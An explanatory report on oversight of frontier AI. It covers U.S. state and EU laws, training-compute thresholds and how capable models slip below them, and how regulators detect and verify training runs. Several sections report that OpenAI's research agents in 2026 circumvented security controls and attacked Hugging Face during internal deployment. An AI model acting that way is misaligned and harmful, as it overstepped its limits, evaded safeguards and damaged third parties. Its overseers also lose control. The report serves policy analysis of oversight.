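# Formal oversight of AI training and deployment: the tools and how they are made enforceable

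## What formal oversight is and who carries it out

Formal oversight of artificial intelligence means finding out what a large AI model can do, checking what its developer says about it, deciding whether the model may be deployed, and acting when the developer breaks a rule. Governments and outside auditors and testers do part of this work, and the AI companies do much of it themselves. It concerns *frontier developers*, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. Each law has its own test for who counts as one, usually based on the amount of computation used in training.

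Formal oversight is concerned with large harms. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The standard example is a model that helps someone develop a biological weapon.

### How a developer makes a model, and where harm can start

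A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called *weights*. In *pre-training*, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text and computer code, and a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting the next word or part of a word. As Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Frontier AI Regulation*, this fairly simple exercise produces surprisingly broad abilities. The developer doesn't choose most of these abilities in advance and has to discover them by testing. Later *tuning* trains the model on narrower material, such as examples of good answers, so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. The *training run* is the whole computation, including tuning.

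The developer's own staff can use the model to write code or run experiments as soon as the weights exist, which is called *internal deployment*. The developer may later release the model publicly by offering a chatbot, letting other companies' software send requests to the model on its own servers, or publishing the weights for anyone to download.

Waiting until release to inspect an AI model, as one might with a car or a drug, can be too late, partly because the model could be stolen first. According to Anderljung and colleagues, training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running a finished one cost vastly less. A thief who copies the weights before release can run the model without paying to train it.

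In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, against Meta's terms. Nobody broke into Meta's servers, but the result was much the same as if someone had, because there is no way to recall a file from everyone who has downloaded it.

Rivals can also catch up without stealing. Seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that beat it on a wide range of tests. An open reproduction of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, took about two years. Anderljung and colleagues warn that their examples may not be typical, and all of them are now old. Still, the examples suggest that holding back one company's model gains a limited amount of time.

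The other reason for acting early is that a model can do damage while only its maker is using it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) for research when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the lawyer Goli Mahdavi described hundreds of agents that "coordinated, circumvented security controls and compromised third-party infrastructure." The agents were not working for a customer, so a rule that applied only after release would not have covered the attack.

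### The four jobs

Formal oversight consists of four jobs: finding out, checking, deciding and enforcing. Overseers have to find out that a training run is under way and what results from it. They have to check the developer's account by testing the model or examining the company's records. They then decide whether training may continue, whether staff may use the model and whether the company may release it to the public. If the developer ignores the decision or lied to get it, they have to impose a fine, issue an order or withdraw a permission.

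Each job depends on the ones before it. An agency can't test a model it doesn't know about, and if it approves a model based on claims nobody checked, the company has in effect approved itself. Someone also has to enforce the agency's decision, or the company can treat it as advice.

California has already had trouble with the first job. Its law on frontier models, SB 53, requires developers to publish safety plans and to notify the government of "critical safety incidents", meaning events that caused or risked severe harm. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, even the attack on Hugging Face, met the threshold for a report. Much of what the public knows about these incidents came from companies that disclosed it voluntarily. Bauer-Kahan is promoting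 a bill to toughen SB 53, so she has reason to stress the gap. But the reporting duty is weaker than it looks if a legislator who works on the subject can't tell whether it covered the year's best-known AI incident.

### A promise and a duty

Suppose a large AI company announces that an outside firm will audit its safety practices every year. The audits are worth having, but the company decides when they start and what the auditor sees. If money gets tight, it can quietly stop them, and critics can do little about it except complain.

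Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes how Illinois's SB 315 makes the same audit mandatory. From 1 January 2028, a frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year must hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce this. A first violation can cost the developer as much as $1 million, and a later one as much as $3 million. The same firm may do exactly the same work as it would without the law, but the Attorney General can act against a developer that skips the audit.

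The penalty is small, though. For a company just over the $500 million threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for one that earns $50 billion it is 0.002%. A penalty that small has to work mostly through embarrassment. Anderljung and colleagues argue that publicity can deter firms when regulators combine it with other tools, and note that financial regulators in the US and the EU publish the names of firms they punish.

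Naming an overseer doesn't by itself oblige companies to cooperate. A paper from the Hoover Institution describes a presidential order of June 2026 that set up a framework for AI companies to share their models with federal evaluators. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out its use as authority for mandatory licensing.

### Who does the overseeing

The company developing a model knows the most about it, because it holds the weights, training records and test results and employs the people who built it. It can also stop a training run immediately, without anyone's permission. Many developers have a *safety framework*, a written policy on which risks they test for, what safeguards each level of risk requires and when they will stop.

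The company has no good reason to be strict with itself, since delay costs money and may let a competitor get ahead. Its knowledge of its own model is also limited, because dangerous abilities can appear without warning and its tests can miss them. Anderljung and colleagues judged that self-regulation alone would probably not be enough for frontier models. The group of 24 included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so this judgment came partly from within the industry, although being listed as an author did not commit anyone to every claim.

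Only government can compel compliance, by demanding documents, imposing fines and, where the law provides for it, forbidding a release. But it starts out knowing very little. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues found that regulators had limited information about AI models, most of it from private groups. American states have so far given the work mainly to existing agencies. New York has placed its new oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, and according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, the state's Attorney General will enforce some of the duties. At the federal level, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models.

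A government office that collects detailed information about frontier models also becomes a target for spies. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that regulators collect only what they clearly need, delete it on a schedule and share it with few people.

The remaining overseers are third parties, such as audit firms, research institutes and specialist testers. They are skilled at testing, and those who work with several companies can compare those companies. Unlike an ordinary auditor, an *embedded evaluator* has continuing, staff-like access inside the developer. But third parties have no power of their own. Unless a law gives them a right of entry, they see only what the company shows them, and the company usually pays them. Even under the mandatory audit in Illinois, the developer hires its own auditor. Bauer-Kahan's bill would instead have the state assign embedded evaluators to the largest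 developers.

There is also a shortage of people to carry out oversight. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists where its contributors went after working on it. One is now at Anthropic, another is at the California Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but they do mean that companies, governments and independent bodies are recruiting from the same small group, which matters whenever someone describes an assessor as independent.

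Ziosi et al. describe SB 53 as combining the overseers' strengths. Companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify the companies' claims. The rules can therefore keep up with the technology, but the approach depends heavily on verification, the part of the system governments have had the least time to build.

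### Two early ways of sorting the tools

Two groups of researchers drew up lists of the available tools in 2023, and people in the field still use their vocabulary.

Anderljung and colleagues sorted oversight tools by purpose. They called for processes for writing safety *standards*, ways to give regulators *visibility* into what developers are doing, and ways to secure *compliance*. Visibility can come from voluntary disclosure, compulsory reports, audits or whistleblower protection. Ways to secure compliance range from voluntary certification, to an authority that can punish violations, to a licence that a company needs to deploy a model or perhaps even to develop one. They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where there is enough evidence of possible large-scale harm and gentler methods look inadequate.

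Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), a group at Stanford that included both lawyers and computer scientists, sorted by legal instrument:

- *disclosure*, where a developer publishes information or hands it to the government;
- *registration*, where it enters itself or its model on an official list;
- *licensing*, where it needs permission before it goes ahead;
- *auditing*, where an outsider checks its claims and practices.

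Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* is much more doubtful that any of this would work. It concludes that each of the four instruments has its own "alignment problem", a play on the term for AI systems that pursue something other than what their makers intended. Licensing, its clearest example, requires a dedicated agency and clear criteria for judging a model before it reaches the market, which would take months, if not years, to establish. The burden also falls hardest on small developers, so a scheme meant to protect the public could impede useful safety research and entrench a few rich companies. The brief adds that many of these concerns apply to the other instruments too.

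The two groups disagree less than they first appear to. Both treat licensing as the most demanding option, and *Frontier AI Regulation* also warns about overregulation. But Anderljung and colleagues start from the danger and ask what would contain it, while Guha and colleagues start from the regulatory instrument and ask whether a real agency could operate it. A workable law has to contain the danger and be practical for an agency to carry out.

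Neither list neatly matches the four jobs. Disclosure and registration help an overseer find out, auditing is a form of checking, and licensing is a form of deciding. The Stanford list has no separate heading for enforcement, while Anderljung and colleagues group it with licensing under compliance. All of this depends on standards, because an auditor needs something to check against.

### The laws and bills

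California, New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws on frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, first. New York's legislature had passed a bill that went further, the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only if lawmakers amended it. According to the New York Law Journal (2025), the amended version does not go substantively further than California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) covers the amendments, which Hochul signed in March 2026. Illinois then added a compulsory outside audit. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) dates the governor's signature to 6 July 2026, while Latham & Watkins dates it to 7 July.

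Congress has passed nothing comparable. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would set national standards for reports, audits and risk assessments. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a legislative tracking page, shows that the bill went to committee on the day it was introduced. It will lapse if it has not passed by 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins. Newsweek also reports a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. No member has formally introduced it, but it makes the future of those state laws less certain.

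California lawmakers introduced several AI bills on the opening day of their new session, including AB 1 and SB 27. The blog post *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes AB 1, Bauer-Kahan's ASSURE Act, as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". SB 27, State Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit the computing power that developers devote to AI research. The session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026).

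The European Union's AI Act is broader than any of these, since it covers AI systems in general and has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. Developers of these models can sign the Act's Code of Practice to show how they meet their duties.

| Law or bill | Date and status |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since 1 August 2024; duties for general-purpose models apply since 2 August 2025 |
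| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Final version dates from 10 July 2025; signing is voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Governor signed it on 29 September 2025; in effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Governor signed it in early July 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 |
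| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill; introduction and referral to House committees on 23 July 2026 |
| California AB 1 | Bill; introduction on 7 December 2026 |
| California SB 27 | Bill; introduction on 7 December 2026 |

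## Deciding which developers and models are covered

Lawmakers first have to decide which AI companies and models the oversight rules will cover. If the rules covered every AI model, they would apply to spam filters and student projects, and a small agency would have little time left for the models that could cause a catastrophe.

Lawmakers can decide which developers and models to cover based on the computation used to train a model, what the model can do, the size of the company, or a mix of these. What the model can do matters most for safety, but Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people often learn this only after training or even releasing the model, and by then it may be too late to act. Governments have therefore mostly used *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a stand-in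 for what it can do. One operation is a FLOP, and a *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply.

### Estimating training compute

A standard rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

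Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, so N should include only these *active* parameters. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 4% below a threshold of 10^26 and almost ten times a threshold of 10^25. Trained on 42 trillion tokens, the same model would have gone over 10^26.

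The calculation can also start from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at top speed. At that rate, the example would take 50,000 of these chips about ten weeks. A real run would take longer because chips don't work at top speed the whole time.

The answer also depends on whether the compute used for later tuning counts. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and up to about 14% in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside a small robotics model. Adding 1% to the example gives 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still under the 10^26 limit, but adding 14% puts it over, at 1.09 × 10^26.

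Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there was no standard method for measuring training compute. They didn't think the details were critical, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year and would soon put a leading developer far past any threshold. That is reasonable for a developer whose compute is growing that quickly, but less reassuring for one that wants to stay just under a threshold of 10^26 operations by stopping at 9.9 × 10^25.

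### Where the laws draw the line

The 10^26 FLOP threshold comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to notify the government about models above it and to share the results of safety tests. The threshold was high at the time. By Belfield's figures, training OpenAI's GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth as much. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state lawmakers kept the number.

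The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer can try to show that its model doesn't belong in this category. The Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold, on grounds such as its capabilities or number of users.

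California's SB 53 defines two tiers of developer. A *frontier developer* is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later tuning. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Every frontier developer has some duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents, but only large ones have to publish a safety framework.

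Lawmakers added the revenue test late and then raised it, for reasons that had little to do with how dangerous a model might be. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, they added a $100 million revenue threshold to the existing compute threshold to avoid overburdening smaller startups. A later Assembly analysis lists an increase in that figure, which ended up at $500 million, among several changes meant to address opponents' objections to the bill.

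AB 1, the bill that would toughen SB 53, would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, according to Mowshowitz. It would also identify large companies by their spending instead of their revenue. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary, the strongest requirements would apply only to frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development.

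The last column of this table applies each line to the 400-billion-parameter model, before any tuning.

| Law or bill | Compute line | Company test | Model at 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | None | Outside |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a presumption | None | Covered |
| California SB 53 | 10^26, including tuning | More duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Outside |
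| California AB 1 (bill) | 10^25 | More duties above $100 million a year in frontier R&D | Covered |

Congress could still change which state coverage rules matter. In November 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released an updated version of the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as setting a federal floor. States can normally go further than a floor, so California could keep a stricter rule. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that would override state laws, could prevent that.

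### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler make the most careful case for compute thresholds. They argue that training compute is the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look, though they call it a crude proxy for what a model can do and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm.

The argument starts from *scaling laws*. A model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes how loss falls predictably as developers increase model size, data and compute. The relationship is a power law, a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them or if they pursue the wrong goals, and people also rely on them more, which makes their failures more damaging.

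Compute is an imperfect measure, but it has practical advantages that other measures lack. It is easy to calculate, and developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Cloud providers can help confirm the figure without revealing how the model works. A developer who cuts compute to escape the rules will generally end up with a weaker model. Because compute costs money, a high threshold excludes universities and small firms. In 2024, Belfield thought regulators could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies in the world.

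The filter should trigger notification and testing, and the test results should then mostly decide which safeguards a model needs. Heim and Koessler would allow some precautions based on compute alone, but only if the regulator can remove them once they prove unnecessary.

On this view, missing a dangerous model is much worse than covering a harmless one. The developer of a harmless model above the compute threshold wastes some money on tests, but a dangerous model below it may never be examined by anyone outside the company. The serious objections to compute thresholds are therefore the ones that explain how a very capable model could stay below them.

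### How a capable model can stay below the line

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. If that rate holds, the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls like this:

| Time | Training compute for the same ability |
|---|---|
| Start | 10^26 FLOP |
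| After 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| After 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| After 3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After about 15 months, a model that would once have needed 10^26 FLOP to train needs only 10^25. After two years, it falls well below even the EU's threshold. Heim and Koessler anticipated this decline but expected it to be gradual. A tenfold drop over 15 months isn't sudden, but lawmakers can easily take that long to amend a law.

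The table may exaggerate the problem for small developers. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements work better at larger scales. In an example with invented numbers, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. A small developer who copies the leading companies' methods may therefore gain less from them. But even if the gain were only threefold a year, the tenfold drop would take a little over two years, so a fixed threshold would still go out of date quickly.

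Later tuning causes a different problem, because a little compute can make a model much more capable. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If tuning adds 1% to the compute of the model at 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, its total rises only to 9.7 × 10^25, but it may be as capable as a model that used between 4.8 × 10^26 and 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP without those improvements.

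Heim and Koessler recommended leaving fine-tuning out of the count of training compute. They argued that scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning used little compute, and that developers fine-tune the same model many times, so regulators would have to keep remeasuring its compute. The AI Act's recitals, the explanatory text at its beginning, instead include both fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

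Newer figures support the EU's approach. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a report by the Japanese news site oaoage, gives numbers that Anthropic published on models with nearly equal pre-training loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, about 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 against o3's 149. The main difference is reinforcement learning, a stage of tuning in which the model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards success. Both o1 and o3 also work through a problem at length before they answer, which accounts for part of their lead. Anthropic warned that a limit based on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. A threshold that covered only pre-training compute would do the same.

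*Distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate examples produced by a large one, is harder to deal with. The small model may gain much of the large model's skill in a particular area, but its compute total doesn't include the compute used to train the large model. By the 6ND estimate, training a 20-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth of the EU's threshold and a little over 1% of California's. The RAISE Act, in the form that New York's legislature first passed in June 2025, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Such a rule covers developers who spend heavily on distillation without covering every hobbyist, but a regulator has to find out where the training examples came from.

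A company can also use more compute when it runs the model. Producing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 8 × 10^11 FLOP for the 400-billion-parameter model. A short answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 8 × 10^14 FLOP, while working on a hard problem for a million tokens takes 8 × 10^17. A company can also run hundreds of copies at once. Longer runs and more copies can make the system much more capable without changing the training total. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents working together, and a training threshold would give the same result for one agent as for all of them.

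Governor Newsom raised a version of these objections in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a broader safety bill. In his veto message, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, considers the narrower law a mistake.

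### Most Claude models of 2026 fall below 10^26

Until late 2026, defenders of the 10^26 compute threshold could reasonably argue that the most capable models would still exceed it. Efficiency gains let other developers match the previous year's models while staying below the threshold, but the leading companies kept using more compute.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published evidence against that answer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to the recent growth in capabilities, though compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

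The 10^26 figure already includes tuning, according to a clarification cited in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The post also quotes Anthropic's statement that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. So a regulator can't bring these models over the threshold just by also counting reinforcement learning.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions. In a reply to the post, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10^26 operations. Under SB 53, a single model above that threshold makes its developer a frontier developer, so if Anthropic has one, it still owes the state a safety framework. But the duties that apply to each frontier model, such as publishing a report before release, don't apply to Anthropic's models below the threshold, however capable they are.

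A company that kept every model at 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP would not be a frontier developer under SB 53, even if it had revenue of $10 billion a year and competed with the best in the world. The revenue test would not cover it, because that test applies only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold. This case is no longer far-fetched, because Anthropic has shown that a company can advance the frontier with models of this size.

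The EU's threshold works better here. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is five times over it, and the Commission can designate a capable model that falls below it. AB 1's threshold would also cover a model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. But "considerably less than 10^26" could mean 5 × 10^25 or 8 × 10^24, and neither threshold would cover a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, so the Commission would have to designate it.

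Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. This weakens the claim that outsiders can verify training compute. A company that rents out chips may be able to check the figure, but researchers who estimate it from a finished model evidently do badly. A regulator would have to rely on the developer's reports, backed by records the regulator can inspect.

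The weak point in Belfield's 2024 proposals is the assumption that more compute would remain a major source of progress. Belfield conceded that the proposals would be "much less motivating" if large gains came from better algorithms, as they now have at one leading company.

### Lower lines, capability tests and company-based rules

The easiest fix is to lower the compute threshold, as AB 1 would. Lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would immediately cover the 400-billion-parameter model again. At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, though, developers could reach the same ability below the new threshold in about 15 months. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering it, and each reduction would cover more developers with less money. AB 1 limits the burden on them by reserving its heaviest duties for companies that spend over $100 million a year on frontier research, which makes a low threshold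 much easier to defend.

The threshold may sometimes need to rise. Heim and Koessler would raise it if regulators learned that models of a given size pose little risk. Chips also get cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller and poorer developers. Because there are reasons to move the threshold in either direction, someone has to be able to adjust it without waiting for a new law. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold. California's SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027, but the department can only recommend changes, which the legislature has to pass. That isn't enough, because a threshold can lose its meaning in 15 months.

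Capability tests would avoid the problem of drift. If a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, it's dangerous whether it took 10^26 or 10^23 FLOP to train. But somebody has to test the model first, and the law has to identify which developers must do so. A rule that covers only models with dangerous abilities gives developers a reason not to look for those abilities. A capability test works better as a second step, or as a way for a regulator to add models that the first filter missed, which is roughly how the EU uses it.

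The remaining option is to attach the rules to the company. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists six criteria for size, one of which is compute. The others are a valuation over $10 billion, more than $1 billion in capital for AI development, more than $500 million a year in spending on AI research and development, the same amount in revenue from AI products, and more than 500 employees working on AI. The proposal also has a separate capability requirement and allows a commission to adjust the 10^26 compute figure by regulation.

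Revenue is easy to check, but it lags behind development. Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised $1 billion in 2024 before it had a product to sell. A company like that could train a frontier model and still have too little revenue to count as large under SB 53. Headcount looks even weaker, especially as AI does more of the research. Spending on research and development is the best of these measures, because it rises when a company begins serious work and includes reinforcement learning, distillation and experiments as well as pre-training. But accountants can move costs around. A law that relies on spending has to specify what counts as frontier research, whether rented chips and affiliates' budgets are included, and who audits the accounts.

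AB 1 goes only partway towards a company-based rule. Its spending test applies only to companies that already count as frontier developers, so a company with no model above 10^25 FLOP would not be covered however much it spent. Bauer-Kahan's summary also describes a duty to assess *frontier models* before internal use and release, so a large developer that distils a very capable model at 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP might not have to assess it. Lawmakers could close both gaps by making high research spending sufficient for coverage on its own, and by requiring covered companies to assess any model nearly as capable as their best one, whatever its size. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that point towards wider coverage, with state standards for all AI companies and independent testing at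 every stage of training and deployment.

A company-based rule can miss a small group that matches last year's frontier cheaply or starts from weights that someone else has published, because such a group may spend far less than $100 million and have no revenue. A compute threshold low enough to catch it would also cover many harmless projects. The practical safeguard may be to control what the group can build on, by preventing theft of the strongest weights and testing models before their developers publish them. Those duties fall on the large companies, which spending is a good way to identify. Ziosi et al. list the choice of covered companies among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years, and Kaplan's figures are a strong reason to stop basing that choice mainly on the size of a training run.

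## Finding out about a training run and checking the report

A law that defines exactly which developers it covers can still fail if nobody notices when one of them starts a training run. The developer knows about the run first, and companies that sell chips or rent out data centres see part of it. A large run is also hard to hide completely because it uses so much hardware and electricity. The laws and bills so far rely mainly on the developer's own report, and the methods for checking these reports are much less advanced than the rules requiring them.

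### Notice by the developer

Under *Article 52* of the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it.

The words "will meet it" allow the notice to come before the model crosses the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the Act's explanation that training takes considerable planning and the developer allocates the compute in advance. For example, a 56-day run training the 400-billion-parameter model with 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP passes 10^25 on the sixth day. The developer knew the size of the run when it reserved the chips, so the notice may be due before training starts rather than around day 20, two weeks after the run passes the threshold.

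According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, the notice must include the information necessary to show that the model meets the condition. A credible compute estimate alone might be enough. If a developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk, but only if it learns about the model some other way.

President Biden's 2023 reporting order required more. As Belfield describes it, companies had to give notice before a frontier training run and describe their physical and computer security. They also had to report large data centres and large foreign computing jobs on data centres owned by US companies. An official could therefore have compared the two kinds of report and asked about any data centre that was big enough for a frontier run but had no matching notice. Both kinds of report ended when President Trump revoked the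 order, and Congress hasn't replaced them.

### Registers of models and chips

A register is a standing list that officials can consult at any time. When Shavit (2023) surveyed the field in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (named after a DeepMind language model), China's internet regulator already had a register of recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see online. But a developer who wants to hide a training run won't enter the model in a register.

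Shavit proposes a register of chips instead. It would start at the factories that can make suitable chips, of which there were fewer than two dozen in the world in 2023. Each company that handles the unfinished chips would be responsible for any that went missing while it had them. When a finished chip reached its final owner, a directory would link the chip's unique number to that owner. The owner would then have to report if the chip was resold or lost. Because no single country controls the supply chain, a group of governments would probably have to run the directory.

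The United States has a small part of such a system. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a category of approved foreign data centres that must keep inventory logs and report twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that enforces US export controls. For other buyers, BIS has licence applications and export filings. These show how many chips a company has received over the years, but not how many are on site now, and the general record-keeping rules don't require an inventory.

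### Checks by chip sellers and data centres

A company that sells or rents out computing power can ask who its customers are and what they want it for. Banks have done this for decades under the name *know your customer*. An exporter would search company filings for hidden owners and check whether the declared use fits the customer's ordinary business. For example, it should question why a small animation studio wants 20,000 AI chips for three months.

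US export law already requires some of this. A chip maker isn't liable for what a reseller does later unless it has "knowledge" of a planned diversion, but it must ask questions when it sees warning signs, and it can't protect itself by avoiding the relevant information. Avellar and Grunewald rate the ownership checks as moderately effective and the comparison with the customer's business as weak. Both work best before a sale and don't show what happens afterwards. They suggest finding that out by auditing how much capacity a cloud provider has supplied to each customer, which export enforcement doesn't yet do.

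Belfield proposes that the largest data centres send auditors ongoing, anonymised reports on usage. Auditors could test those reports by sending a mathematical puzzle to a randomly chosen chip. A chip reported as idle should return the answer quickly, and a late answer suggests that it is running something undeclared. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use.

These checks work better when developers rent data centres than when they own them. A developer that trains in its own data centre is reporting on itself. For the largest developers, the data centre's reports therefore need an outside check as much as the developer's notice does.

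### The monthly reports in SB 27

Newsweek reports that California's SB 27 would require developers to publish monthly figures for the computing power they devote to reducing risk, to research and development, and to serving customers. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that these "frontier visibility reports" would also cover what the developer's frontier models can do, and include surveys of employees on matters such as how much AI speeds up their work. The requirement would apply to companies that have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. State Senator Josh Becker expects the bill to apply to five labs, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

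Monthly figures could show a change that a single notice would not. If the research share jumped from 50% to 70% in two months, the company would have started something large, even if no single model had crossed a threshold. But SB 27 would also limit how much compute these companies may spend on research, which would give them a reason to report a low share.

They could do so because the bill counts operations but, as Lifland and colleagues point out, lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a company uses half its chips for research and half to serve customers, and that the research chips run at 40% of top speed and the others at 20%. Research accounts for 50% of the total if the company counts the operations its chips could have performed, and 67% if it counts the operations they actually performed. The company could honestly report either figure, and would naturally pick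 the lower one. Developers with several types of chip have even more choice.

Independent verification would start only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the research limit is due to begin. SB 27 would create an enforceable duty to publish the figures, but until then the state agency would have no power to audit them, so there would be very little assurance that they are right. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate this weakness. Becker has said that the cost of independent evaluation is still undecided.

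### Checking a report against the hardware

Suppose a developer reports training the 400-billion-parameter model on 50,000 chips. Shavit uses 10^15 operations per second as the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Chips spend part of a run waiting for data or for each other, so assume that they average 40% of that speed:

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second

9.6 × 10^25 ÷ (2 × 10^19) = 4.8 × 10^6 seconds, or about 56 days

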